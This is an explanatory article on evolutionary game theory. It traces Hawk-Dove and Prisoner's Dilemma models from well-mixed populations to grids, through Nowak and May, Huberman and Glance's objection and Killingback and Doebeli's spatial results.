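# Clusters of doves in spatial Hawk-Dove games

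## What is the Hawk-Dove game, and what does it predict when everyone mixes?

The Hawk-Dove game is a mathematical model of a contest between two animals over something both want, such as a territory or a mate. A hawk always fights, while a dove shares with another dove and gives way to a hawk. In evolutionary game theory, a strategy spreads when its followers leave more offspring, or attract more imitators, than others do. In a very large population whose members meet at random, the proportion of hawks to doves settles at a level that depends only on how the value of the prize compares with the harm from an injury. Killingback and Doebeli found in 1996 that on a grid, where players meet only their neighbours, doves can gather in clusters and the proportion changes. Researchers measure the effect of these clusters by comparison with the random-mixing result.

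### Why animals seldom fight to the death

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked why fights between members of one species so rarely cause serious injury. Since the winner gains mates or territory, one might expect natural selection to produce the deadliest weapons and the most ruthless use of them. Yet in many snake species the males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. The Arabian oryx has horns that point so far backwards that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight.

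The accepted explanation for restraint in animal fights was that it benefits the species, because all-out fighting would injure too many members. Maynard Smith and Price doubted this because it relies on selection between groups, which they thought was effective only in rather special circumstances. They looked instead for a reason why restraint would benefit the individual animal.

They used game theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had devised for conflicts between people who reason about their choices. The theory also applies to animals that don't reason because, as Maynard Smith (1989) wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, "natural selection replaces reason". Payoffs are even easier to interpret for animals than for people. It is hard to put money and injury on one scale for a person, but Maynard Smith (1974) pointed out in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*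 that every outcome of an animal contest can naturally be measured by its contribution to reproductive success.

The 1973 paper contained an earlier form of the game. Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies and simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings. A win earned 60 points and a serious injury lost 100, with smaller amounts for scratches and time saved. Each dangerous move had a one in ten chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Hawk always used dangerous tactics, while Mouse never did and fled from any opponent that used them. In a population of Mice, a Hawk averaged 80 points per contest and a Mouse 29. In a population of Hawks, a Mouse averaged 19.5 points and a Hawk lost an average of 19.5. Each strategy therefore did better than the other when it was rare, and a population of only these two would have balanced at about 57 per cent Hawks.

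When all five strategies competed, the stable one was Retaliator, which fights by convention until its opponent escalates, then escalates in return. This result depended partly on the numbers used. If a single dangerous move injures the opponent nine times in ten, striking first is such an advantage that Hawk becomes stable. The two-strategy game that biologists now use leaves out retaliation and keeps only the contrast between fighting and yielding, with Dove replacing Mouse.

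### The payoffs and the stable mix

Let V be the value of the resource and C the cost of an injury, with C greater than V. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | (V − C)/2 | V |
| A dove earns | 0 | V/2 |

Two hawks fight until one is injured. Each is equally likely to gain V or lose C, so each averages (V − C)/2. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole resource, and the dove leaves unhurt with nothing. Two doves either split the resource or compete for it through a harmless display that each is equally likely to win, so each averages V/2. With V = 4 and C = 6, a hawk earns −1 against a hawk and 4 against a dove, while a dove earns 0 against a hawk and 2 against a dove.

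Now suppose that a share x of the population are hawks and that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The average payoffs of a hawk and a dove are

f_H = x(V − C)/2 + (1 − x)V

f_D = (1 − x)V/2

and the difference between them simplifies to

f_H − f_D = (V − xC)/2.

Hawks earn more than doves when x is below V/C, less when x is above it, and the same when x equals V/C. With V = 4 and C = 6, the payoffs are equal at x = ⅔, where a hawk earns ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 4 = ⅔ and a dove earns ⅓ × 2 = ⅔. The lecture notes *Introduction to Game Theory* explain this balance using the two extremes. A lone hawk among doves earns V while the doves earn V/2, so hawks increase. A lone dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks average (V − C)/2, which is negative, so doves increase.

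Maynard Smith and Price gave this kind of balance a general definition. A strategy is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if no rare alternative can do better when almost everyone uses it. In Maynard Smith's 1974 paper, strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either I earns more against I than J does, or the two earn the same against I and I earns more against J than J does.

In the Hawk-Dove game, playing hawk with probability V/C passes the test, while neither pure strategy does. Hawk and dove earn the same against an opponent who follows this strategy, so every alternative ties on the first part of the test. The second part compares how the two strategies do against a rare alternative that plays hawk with some other probability q. Against that alternative, hawk earns (V − qC)/2 more than dove, and the V/C strategy plays hawk more often than the alternative does by V/C − q.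 The V/C strategy's advantage is the product of these two differences, C(V/C − q)²/2, which is positive for every q other than V/C.

A population can produce this mix in two ways. Two thirds of its members might be lifelong hawks and the rest lifelong doves, or every member might play hawk with probability two thirds in each contest. The calculation is the same for both in a well-mixed population.

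Equal payoffs locate the balance without showing how a population would reach it. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied an equation of motion. They assumed that each individual keeps one strategy for life and passes it to its offspring, and that the number of individuals using a strategy grows at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff. If hawks multiply at the rate f_H and the population as a whole at the average rate f̄, then the share of hawks changes at the rate

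dx/dt = x(f_H − f̄).

This is the replicator equation. The average payoff is f̄ = x f_H + (1 − x) f_D, so f_H − f̄ equals (1 − x)(f_H − f_D), and putting in the difference found above gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(V − xC)/2.

The right-hand side is zero at x = 0, x = 1 and x = V/C. It is positive between 0 and V/C and negative between V/C and 1, so any population that contains both types moves towards V/C. In the example the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3x), and populations that start with 10 per cent or 90 per cent hawks both approach two thirds hawks. Taylor and Jonker showed that in games with two strategies, a population mix is stable under this equation exactly when it passes the ESS test. When generations are discrete, an ESS can be unstable because the population can overshoot it, and they gave an example with three strategies.

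In the stable mix, everyone averages a payoff of (1 − V/C)V/2, which is ⅔ in the example, while an all-dove population would average 2. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, call a situation like this a social dilemma because selection leads to a lower average payoff than full cooperation would bring. This is why researchers who study cooperation, and not only those who study animal combat, became interested in whether space could raise the share of doves.

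### The snowdrift game and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The stable mix depends only on the ratio r = V/C, as rescaling the payoffs shows. Subtracting the hawk-hawk payoff, (V − C)/2, from all four entries and dividing the results by C/2 gives two doves 1 each and two hawks 0 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 1 + r and the dove earns 1 − r. In a well-mixed population where a fraction x are hawks, a hawk's advantage over a dove is then r − x. When r is small, an injury takes away much more than the prize is worth, and the stable mix has few hawks.

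Much of the later literature describes the same game as a story about cooperation. In Hauert's (2004) online tutorial, *Cooperation in structured populations*, a snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers. Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the snow takes labour worth c, with b greater than c. If both shovel, they share the work and each earns b − c/2. If only one does, the shoveller earns b − c and the idler earns b. If neither does, both earn nothing. Dividing everything by b − c/2 gives 1 for two shovellers, 0 for two idlers, 1 + r for an idler whose partner shovels and 1 − r for that partner, where r is now c/(2b − c).

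The rescaled payoffs are those of the Hawk-Dove game, with cooperators as doves and defectors as hawks, and the stable share of cooperators is 1 − r. To translate directly, set b = (V + C)/2 and c = V. The contest with V = 4 and C = 6 corresponds to a snowdrift with b = 5 and c = 4, and r is two thirds in both. (Hauert's tutorial prints r for the Hawk-Dove game as twice the resource divided by the sum of resource and injury cost, but his own substitution gives V/C.)

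The Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of cooperation, looks very similar. A cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b, while a defector gives up nothing and provides nothing. The table compares the games.

| Encounter | Hawk-Dove | Hawk-Dove, rescaled | Snowdrift | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk or defector against dove or cooperator | V | 1 + r | b | b |
| Two doves or cooperators | V/2 | 1 | b − c/2 | b − c |
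| Dove or cooperator against hawk or defector | 0 | 1 − r | b − c | −c |
| Two hawks or defectors | (V − C)/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column the highest payoff goes to the exploiter, and mutual cooperation comes second. The games differ in the last two rows. In the Hawk-Dove and snowdrift games, the exploited player does better than a player in a pair of hawks or defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the exploited player does worse than a mutual defector, so defection is the best reply whatever the other player does, and cooperators die out in a well-mixed population. In the Hawk-Dove game, the best reply is always the opposite of the opponent's strategy, so both types persist.

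If V exceeds C, fighting is worthwhile even against a hawk, and the Hawk-Dove game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Doebeli and Hauert note that the snowdrift game changes in the same way when the cost of the labour, c, is greater than the benefit of getting home, b, but less than 2b.

### From random meetings to a grid

The figure V/C assumes that the population is very large and that its members pair off at random, as Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini explain in *Hawks and Doves on Small-World Networks*. If only the first assumption fails, the balance changes little. In a population of N players, a hawk cannot meet itself, and correcting for this puts equal payoffs at NV/C + 1 hawks, one more than the uncorrected NV/C. *Introduction to Game Theory* includes a simulation with 200 players, 20 of them hawks at the start, and a benefit of 2 against a cost of 3. At each step, one random player compares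 itself with another and adopts the other's strategy if it earns more. The hawks rise to about two thirds of the population, as V/C predicts.

Spatial models drop the assumption of random pairing. When players meet only those around them, a hawk's payoff depends on how many doves live next to it, and that number can differ greatly from the population average. The usual model is a lattice, a regular grid of sites with one player on each. Most of the work on doves uses the Moore neighbourhood, the eight sites surrounding a player on a square grid, which *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert 2002) describes as the sites within reach of a chess king's move. Some studies use only the four nearest sites, the von Neumann neighbourhood. Simulations commonly join the opposite edges of the grid so that every site has the same number of neighbours.

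Each player plays against all its neighbours and adds up or averages the payoffs. An update rule then determines whether the player keeps its strategy or adopts a neighbour's. Three such rules recur in the literature.

- Under best-takes-over, a site adopts the strategy of the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. Chance enters only, in some versions, to break ties.
- Under proportional updating, a site draws a strategy at random from itself and its neighbours, and each player's chance of being the model is proportional to its payoff. A site can therefore copy a player who earned less.
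- Under the replicator rule, a site compares itself with one random neighbour. If the neighbour earned more, the site copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large well-mixed population this kind of copying leads back to the replicator equation.

These families have variants. For example, all the neighbours compete for the site at once in the version of the replicator rule on EvoLudo, Hauert's simulation website.

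The three rules can give very different results at the same site. With V = 4 and C = 6 again, a dove with two hawks and six doves around it earns an average of 6 × 2 ÷ 8 = 1.5. Suppose that the six neighbouring doves also have two hawk neighbours each, and so earn 1.5 as well, and that each of the two hawks borders three hawks and five doves, and so earns (5 × 4 − 3) ÷ 8 = 2.125. Under best-takes-over, the dove is certain to become a hawk.

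Under the replicator rule, it has a 2 in 8 chance of looking at a hawk. It then copies that hawk with probability 0.625 ÷ 5, where 5 is the largest possible gap between two players' payoffs. Its overall chance of copying a hawk is therefore 1 in 32.

Payoffs in this game can be negative, so proportional updating can't use them directly as weights. Tomassini and colleagues therefore add C to every payoff. Here, that gives each of the seven doves (including the site itself) a weight of 7.5 and each of the two hawks a weight of 8.125. The site then has about a 24 per cent chance of becoming a hawk, barely above the 22 per cent it would have if it copied one of the nine players at random.

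The added constant matters because proportional updating depends on the ratios between payoffs, and adding a constant changes those ratios. If the same rule uses the rescaled payoffs of 0, 1 − r, 1 and 1 + r instead, the chance in this example rises from 24 to 26 per cent, though the game and its stable mix are the same. The larger the constant, the closer the rule comes to copying without regard to payoff. Two studies that both report "proportional updating" at the same r may therefore have simulated selection of different strength.

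Best-takes-over and the replicator rule do not have this problem as long as all players have the same number of neighbours. Adding a constant to each payoff raises every player's income by the same amount, so it does not change rankings or differences. Multiplying the payoffs multiplies all the differences by the same factor, which the replicator rule cancels by dividing each difference by the largest possible one.

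When players add up their payoffs and have different numbers of neighbours, raising every payoff by the same amount can change who is ahead. A player who earns 2 from each of two meetings leads one who earns 1 from each of three, by 4 to 3. Adding 2 to every payoff puts the second player ahead, by 9 to 8. Averaging payoffs over meetings avoids this reversal.

Simulations also differ in when sites update. In synchronous updating, all players meet their neighbours and then all sites update at once, as in a species whose generations do not overlap. In asynchronous updating, one randomly chosen site updates at a time, as in a species with overlapping generations, so a new hawk or dove affects its neighbours' payoffs before the next site updates. On a grid of N sites, N of these updates count as one generation.

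## How did Nowak and May show that cooperators can survive on a grid?

Four years before Killingback and Doebeli put hawks and doves on a grid, Martin Nowak and Robert May did the same with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a 1992 paper in *Nature*, they reported that cooperators, who die out in a well-mixed population, can persist indefinitely when everyone plays only with neighbours. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder test for cooperation than the Hawk-Dove game, because some doves survive in the Hawk-Dove game even when players mix at random.

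The political scientist Robert Axelrod put the game on a grid before Nowak and May did. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he gave each player four neighbours and let it copy the most successful of them. His players met repeatedly and could retaliate against a defector. Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, recount that a single constant defector spread through a population of retaliators in the shape of a snowflake, leaving islands of cooperation between its arms. Nowak and May removed both repetition and memory. Each of their players either always cooperates or always defects, so any cooperation that survives must do so because of the grid.

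### A Prisoner's Dilemma with one parameter

Nowak and May reduced the game to a single number, b. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns b, which is greater than 1, and the cooperator earns 0. Two defectors earn 0 each. A larger b makes defecting more tempting.

In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, an exploited cooperator does worse than a mutual defector, but in Nowak and May's game both earn nothing. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review, says some researchers call this version a "weak" Prisoner's Dilemma. It lies on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Hawk-Dove game. If V equals C, the rescaled Hawk-Dove payoffs from the previous section are 2 for a hawk against a dove, 1 for each of two doves and 0 otherwise, which is Nowak and May's game with b = 2. Setting the payoffs to exactly zero is mostly a convenience. May reports in *Necessity and Chance*,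 the text of a 1994 lecture, that giving mutual defectors a small positive payoff did not qualitatively change any of the findings.

The replicator equation shows what would happen without the grid. If a share p of a well-mixed population cooperates, a cooperator averages p and a defector averages bp. The equation then becomes

dp/dt = −(b − 1)p²(1 − p),

which is negative for every mixture of the two types. The decline slows as cooperators become rare, since defectors then find fewer of them to exploit, but it never reverses.

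### The rules on the grid

Nowak and May used the Moore neighbourhood, summed payoffs and synchronous best-takes-over, so only the starting arrangement is random. A site's next strategy depends on the scores in its 3 × 3 block. Each score depends on the strategies of that player and its neighbours, so the current strategies of 25 players determine the site's next one.

In the main version, each player also plays against itself. May thought this reasonable if a site stands for an organised group that holds a territory. Self-play favours cooperators because it gives them an extra point and gives defectors nothing. In a square block of four cooperators surrounded by defectors, each cooperator earns 3 from the others and 1 from itself, while a defector next to the block touches at most two cooperators and earns 2b. The block therefore grows whenever b is below 2. Without self-play, each cooperator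 earns only 3, and the block disappears once b exceeds 1.5. A lone cooperator dies at once in either version.

Later studies differ in whether they include self-play, and the critical values of b differ accordingly.

### What happens as b rises

A cooperator's score is always a whole number and a defector's is a whole multiple of b, so a small change in b usually has no effect. The behaviour changes only when b passes certain fractions, where a defector's score overtakes a cooperator's.

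The two most important changes concern large blocks. With self-play, a defector at the corner of a big square of defectors in a field of cooperators has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b. The cooperators around that corner also border cooperators further out, who earn the maximum of 9, so defectors gain ground at the corners if b is above 1.8 (5b > 9). Along a side, each defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b, while the cooperator facing it has five and earns 6. Cooperators therefore gain ground along the sides if b is below 2 (3b < 6). Without self-play, the cooperators' scores fall to 8 and 5, and the critical values become 8/5 and 5/3.

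| | With self-play | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Only clusters of cooperators keep growing | b below 1.8 | b below 1.6 |
| Both kinds of cluster can grow | b from 1.8 to 2 | b from 1.6 to 1.67 |
| Only clusters of defectors keep growing | b above 2 | b above 1.67 |
| Share of cooperators in the middle range | about 0.318 | about 0.30 |

*Spatial Games*, a textbook chapter by Nowak (2006), illustrates the sequence without self-play on a 100 × 100 grid. At b = 1.10 nearly everyone cooperates. A few thin lines of defectors stay in place, and isolated defectors blink. A lone defector earns 8.8, more than any cooperator can, so all eight neighbours copy it. The new defectors at the corners then earn only 5.5 and those on the sides 3.3, while each of the eight borders a cooperator who earns at least 6. All eight therefore return to cooperating, and the cycle repeats.

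At b = 1.24 the lines of defectors start to join up. At 1.35 they form a pulsating network whose strands alternate between one and three sites in width. At 1.55 the network is irregular and static, with cooperators in the majority. At 1.65 defectors are the majority, and clusters of cooperators keep growing, colliding, breaking up and forming again. At 1.70 the grid is almost static, with a few compact clusters of cooperators among the defectors.

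The middle range of b, between 1.8 and 2 with self-play, attracted the most attention. There, the share of cooperators fluctuated around 0.318 from almost any starting mixture, even though the pattern kept changing. Outside this range, the final share depended strongly on the starting arrangement. Antonov, Burovski and Shchur (2021), in *Mean-field interactions in evolutionary spatial games*, confirmed these findings with 100 runs at each value of b on a 400 × 400 grid without self-play. The long-run share of cooperators jumped at b = 3/2, 8/5 and 5/3. Between 8/5 and 5/3, every player eventually changed strategy, while on either side of that range some players settled permanently on one strategy.

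In 1993, Nowak and May published a longer study, *The Spatial Dilemmas of Evolution*, which described the static and chaotic patterns in more detail and concluded more generally that strategies that exclude each other in a well-mixed population may coexist in space. This held on other grids, though the details varied. With four neighbours and no self-play, Nowak puts the range of constant change between 4/3 and 3/2. On a hexagonal grid, he found coexistence but no such range.

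Coexistence also occurs with the payoffs of a strict Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002) ran one on a 40 × 40 grid with four neighbours, paying 3.5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 0.5 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Half the players cooperated at the start. Within a few generations only scattered islands of cooperators remained, but these then grew until cooperators were the majority. Defectors took over in some simulations by Lindgren and Nordahl (1994), described by Nowak and Sigmund, which also varied the payoff for mutual defection and again used four neighbours. With mutual cooperation worth 1 and an exploited cooperator earning 0, this happened when the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator and for mutual defection added up to more than 2.

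### The patterns that grow from one defector

Nowak and May also started the game with a single defector in the middle of a field of cooperators. The rules are the same in every direction, so the pattern keeps the symmetry of its start. With self-play and b between 1.8 and 2, the defector becomes a 3 × 3 square and then a 5 × 5 square. The sides are then long enough for cooperators to retake the middle of each one in the next generation, while defectors spread outwards from the corners. Over many generations, this produces an intricate figure containing smaller copies of earlier shapes. May compared the results to lace doilies, rose windows and Persian carpets.

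The geometry gives an estimate of the share of cooperators. After t generations the figure is 2t + 1 sites wide. Whenever t is a power of 2, its outline is a square again and the share of cooperators inside it is at its lowest. From then until the next doubling, the corners advance and the sides retreat. After i further generations, roughly 4 × 2i × (2t + 1 − 2i) cooperators stand inside a square of (2t + 1 + 2i)² sites. With s = i/t and t very large, their share is 4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)². Averaging this from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

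4 ∫₀¹ s(1 − s)/(1 + s)² ds = 12 ln 2 − 8 ≈ 0.318.

The estimate fits the symmetrical figures better than you would expect from such a crude method. It also fits the irregular patterns that grow from random starts, and May admitted that he and Nowak did not know why.

A finite grid has a finite number of possible arrangements, so the pattern must eventually freeze or repeat. Nowak points out that this can take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

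Cooperators can also spread from small groups. Without self-play and with b between 3/2 and 5/3, a particular group of ten cooperators, which Nowak calls a walker, moves across a field of defectors while keeping its shape. A single walker changes little, but when two collide, cooperators can start to spread in all directions.

### Huberman and Glance's objection

In 1993 Huberman and Glance argued in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* that these results came from synchronous updating, in which all players change at the same moment. In most social settings people act at different times, so Huberman and Glance thought that a simulation of such settings should update at most one player at a time.

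They repeated Nowak and May's experiment on a 99 × 99 grid with self-play and a single defector in the centre. With synchronous updating, they obtained the same symmetrical figure, which they showed at generation 217. With asynchronous updating, the whole grid was defecting within about a hundred generations. They reported the same outcome from any start that included at least one defector. They did not state the value of b, but the figure they reproduced occurs when b is between 1.8 and 2.

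A straight border between cooperators and defectors shows why timing can matter so much. Suppose b = 1.9. A defector on the border earns 5.7 and the cooperator opposite earns 6, so under synchronous updating the whole front row of defectors switches to cooperation at once and the border stays straight. If only one of them switches, the defectors on either side of it gain a fourth cooperating neighbour and earn 7.6. No cooperator next to them earns more than 7, so they keep defecting. The new cooperator now borders two defectors who earn more than any cooperator next to it, so it goes back to defecting when it next updates. Nowak's general point is that random timing disturbs straight borders, and irregular borders favour defectors.

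Huberman and Glance also considered whether synchronous updating could represent delays in the spread of information. They updated one player at a time but used out-of-date scores. More cooperation survived when the delay was longer, but the behaviour still differed from that under synchronous updating, so they did not accept delay as a justification for the original method.

Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, explored the range between strict simultaneity and strict turn-taking by letting each site update with probability p at every step, with b = 1.83 and self-play. Cooperators survived in the long run only when p was above about 0.9. Just below that value they lasted a very long time and then collapsed, and at lower values they vanished quickly. Huberman and Glance were therefore right about the range of b from 1.8 to 2, where coexistence depends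 on nearly all sites updating together, but their experiments did not show what happens at lower values of b.

### The 1994 reply

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May answered in two 1994 papers, one titled *More Spatial Games*. They varied the timing of updates, the amount of chance in copying and the arrangement of the players. They also defended using discrete time for species that have a period of interaction followed by a period of reproduction.

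To add chance, they let a site's next strategy depend on all the scores around it instead of only the highest. A neighbour's chance of taking over the site is proportional to its score raised to a power m. With m = 0, scores make no difference. With m = 1, the rule is proportional updating, and as m grows it approaches best-takes-over. For example, if a cooperator with a score of 6 competes for a site against a defector with a score of 3, the cooperator's chance is 2 in 3 when m = 1, 4 in 5 when m = 2 and about 99.9 per cent when m = 10.

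Nowak and Sigmund summarise the results for b between 1 and 2. Under best-takes-over, coexistence at high b required synchronous updating, as Huberman and Glance had found. Elsewhere, cooperators survived in large regions of the map of b and m, whether sites updated together or one at a time. With m = 1, they survived over a wider range of b when sites updated one at a time. The range was small under either timing, though, because members of a cooperating patch earn well but their advantage does little to create new cooperators outside it.

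In an example from Nowak's textbook, a 3 × 3 block of cooperators invades a field of defectors under asynchronous best-takes-over, with b = 1.59 and no self-play. At that value, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 7.95, just less than the 8 earned by a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators. Defectors therefore lack the advantage at corners that they have in the range of b that Huberman and Glance tested.

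Cooperators and defectors still coexisted when the players were scattered at random over a plane and everyone within a given radius counted as a neighbour. However, cooperators died out if the radius was too large, and their final share depended on the starting conditions. Nowak found no constantly shifting patterns on these irregular grids.

Allowing empty sites helped cooperators a good deal. If a site surrounded by low earners can stay vacant, defectors end up with empty sites around them, and cooperators can move into those sites. In these simulations, cooperation persisted even with m = 1 and very large values of b.

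If the rules involve chance, a finite population must in principle end up all cooperators or all defectors, because neither type can return after it has disappeared. "Persistence" in these cases means coexistence for an extremely long time.

The reply successfully defended the general claim that space can preserve cooperation, but not the symmetrical figures. May agreed that the figures cannot arise if copying involves any chance or if the timing or layout is at all irregular, and he gave them no direct biological significance. *On Long-Term Species Coexistence in Five-Species Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Games* (2024) still cites Huberman and Glance's work as a notable replication and calls the figures artefacts of synchronous updating. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) concludes that later studies mostly supported Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May on coexistence,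 and found that cooperation was lost only in particular versions of the game or when players had short memories.

### Coexistence without equal payoffs

*More Spatial Games* also reported that two strategies can coexist on a grid while earning different average payoffs. This is impossible in a well-mixed population under the replicator equation, because the strategy that earns more must increase. On a grid, the strategy with the higher average can decline steadily to extinction.

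This happens because a population average includes many players who never meet the other type. Suppose cooperators fill one half of a large grid and defectors the other, with self-play and b = 2.1. Cooperators far from the border earn 9 and defectors far from it earn 0, so cooperators have a much higher average. At the border, however, a defector earns 6.3 and a cooperator 6. If players compare themselves with one random neighbour and copy only those who earn more, defectors gain ground first. The interior cooperators' high payoffs do not help cooperation spread, because their neighbours already cooperate.

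Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May found a related failure of the usual test for whether a rare strategy can invade. With proportional updating, cooperators may die out even if a lone cooperator leaves more than one successor on average. This happens when small clusters form but larger ones cannot grow much, so a run of bad luck eventually eliminates them.

These findings matter for the Hawk-Dove game because hawks and doves can coexist on a grid without earning equal average payoffs. The share of doves can therefore settle above or below 1 − V/C, the share at which average payoffs are equal in a well-mixed population.

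## What did Killingback and Doebeli find when they put hawks and doves on a grid?

Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli applied Nowak and May's method to the Hawk-Dove game in a 1996 paper, *Spatial Evolutionary Game Theory*. Because doves can survive without a grid, Killingback and Doebeli could study how common doves become on one, as well as whether they persist. Hawks generally made up a smaller share of the population than V/C, the share the replicator equation predicts. They also saw abrupt changes in behaviour as V/C varied. When they added more strategies, one called Retaliator did much better on the grid than it does in a well-mixed population.

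### The game as a cellular automaton

A spatial evolutionary game consists of a set of strategies, a table of payoffs, a grid, a neighbourhood and an update rule. According to Tomassini and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, Killingback and Doebeli's 1996 game used a synchronous best-takes-over rule, in which all players update at once and each copies the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Players did not play against themselves. Hauert (2002) matched the game to a setting with the eight Moore neighbours and a large majority of doves at the start.

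Best-takes-over needs a tie-breaking rule when several sites share the highest payoff. Tomassini and colleagues pick one of the tied sites at random, while in Hauert's simulations the site being updated keeps its current strategy.

A grid that changes in this way is a cellular automaton. Each cell is in one of a few states, and all cells update at the same time by a fixed rule that depends only on their surroundings. As in Nowak and May's game, a site's next strategy depends on the 25 players in the 5 × 5 block centered on it. With two strategies, there are 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) possible blocks, and the rule amounts to a list that assigns hawk or dove to each.

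In the rescaled payoffs, a dove earns 1 − r from a hawk, where r is V/C, while a cooperator in Nowak and May's game earns nothing from a defector. This is the main difference between the two games, and it means that a dove at the edge of a group loses less than a cooperator in the same position.

### How the share of hawks compares with V/C

*Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, Drossel's (2018) review for physicists, reports that doves were more common on Killingback and Doebeli's grid than in the well-mixed model. Drossel concludes that spatial structure promotes cooperative strategies. This is too general, because Hauert and Doebeli found in 2004 that space often reduces the share of doves when players copy one another in other ways. Tomassini and colleagues describe the 1996 result more cautiously, saying that the share of doves is "often" higher than the theory predicts.

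Their own replication used 2,500 players on a 50 × 50 grid with opposite edges joined. For each setting they ran 50 simulations of 5,000 generations and averaged the share of doves over the last ten generations. The grid favoured doves under synchronous best-takes-over, as Killingback and Doebeli had reported, but no other rule in the replication gave doves such an advantage. Populations that began with 10, 50 or 90 per cent doves behaved much alike in the long run.

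Hauert examined many more games, but in shorter runs. He kept the payoffs at 1 each when two doves met and 0 each when two hawks met. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk earned T and the dove earned S, and he varied these two payoffs independently. For each pair of values he ran ten simulations on a 51 × 51 grid, starting with either 20 or 80 per cent doves. He let the population settle for 24 generations, then averaged the share of doves over the next 24.

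On the Moore grid, space favoured doves when T was roughly between 1 and 2, and hawks when T was above 2. In the standard Hawk-Dove game, T equals 1 + V/C, which is between 1 and 2, so the game always falls in the range where doves can gain. Even there, Hauert found that the result was sensitive to the update rule and the starting mixture, and he cited Killingback and Doebeli's setting as one that favours doves. When each player had only four neighbours, space generally favoured hawks.

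Hauert thus disagrees with Tomassini and colleagues about whether the starting mixture matters. The length of the runs may explain this, since his lasted 48 generations and theirs lasted 5,000. Hauert chose short runs so that a strategy would not have time to spread around the whole grid and meet itself. He acknowledged that this tends to overestimate the rarer strategy.

Tomassini and colleagues also followed the first 100 generations at V/C = 0.7, starting with equal numbers of hawks and doves. Under best-takes-over, the share of doves dropped suddenly, recovered, and then fluctuated less and less. The drop was much sharper when all sites updated together than when they updated one at a time. Doves survived in every run at this value.

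The payoffs explain the drop and the recovery. In a random half-and-half mixture, a typical player has four hawk neighbours and four dove neighbours. At r = 0.7, a hawk with these neighbours earns 4 × 1.7 = 6.8 in the rescaled payoffs and a dove earns 4 + 4 × 0.3 = 5.2, so most sites copy a hawk. Once hawks have taken over an area, they mostly meet other hawks and earn nothing from those encounters. A lone dove among them earns 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, while each hawk next to it earns only 1.7, so all eight of those hawks become doves.

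### Why the share changes in jumps

Tomassini and colleagues compare the dynamics that Killingback and Doebeli saw to phase transitions, which are abrupt changes such as the freezing of water. Their own runs also showed discontinuous jumps under best-takes-over, which they attribute to the rule's lack of randomness. Hauert likewise found that the share of doves settled at several separate levels, though these were less distinct with eight neighbours than with four.

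As in Nowak and May's game, the behaviour changes only when one type's score overtakes the other's. In the rescaled payoffs, a dove with h hawk neighbours earns a total of 8 − hr, and a hawk with k dove neighbours earns k(1 + r). The hawk earns more than the dove when

r > (8 − k)/(k + h).

Changing r never alters the order among the doves or among the hawks, so it matters only at the fractions in this formula. For k and h from 0 to 8, the formula gives 39 different fractions between 0 and 1, ranging from 1/15 to 7/8.

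The automaton is exactly the same for all values of V/C between one threshold fraction and the next. No threshold lies between 3/5 and 5/8, so a grid at V/C = 0.61 passes through the same patterns as one with the same starting arrangement at 0.62. In a well-mixed population, the same change would raise the stable share of hawks from 61 to 62 per cent.

The share of hawks on the grid therefore changes in steps, while the classical prediction rises in a straight line. Along each step, the grid's share of hawks stays constant as the prediction rises, so any advantage the grid gives doves is largest just before the next jump. Some of the 39 fractions may not produce a visible jump, because the arrangements they refer to are rare or cannot occur next to each other.

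Convenient values of V and C often make V/C exactly equal to one of these fractions. With V = 2 and C = 4, V/C is 1/2. A hawk with five dove neighbours then earns 5 × 2 − 3 = 7 in the original payoffs, and a dove with one hawk neighbour also earns 7, so programs that break ties differently can give different results. The same problem arises with V = 4 and C = 6, because 2/3 is also one of these fractions.

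### Static, periodic and irregular patterns

Drossel notes that Killingback and Doebeli's automaton, like Nowak and May's, produced a variety of patterns in space and time, and even chaos. A single hawk in a large field of doves shows how the type of pattern depends on V/C. The hawk earns 8(1 + r) and each dove next to it earns 8 − r, so for any value of r, all eight neighbours become hawks in the next generation. The fate of the resulting 3 × 3 block depends on how the payoffs of hawks and doves compare along its border.

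| V/C | What a single hawk among doves becomes |
|---|---|
| Below 3/7 (0.43) | A 3 × 3 block, then a single hawk again, repeating every two generations |
| From 3/7 to 1/2 | A 3 × 3 block, then a cross of five hawks, then a single hawk, repeating every three generations |
| From 1/2 to 3/5 | A 3 × 3 block that never changes |
| From 3/5 to 5/6 (0.83) | A figure that grows at the corners while doves retake the middle of each side |
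| Above 5/6 | A figure that grows at the corners while its sides hold |

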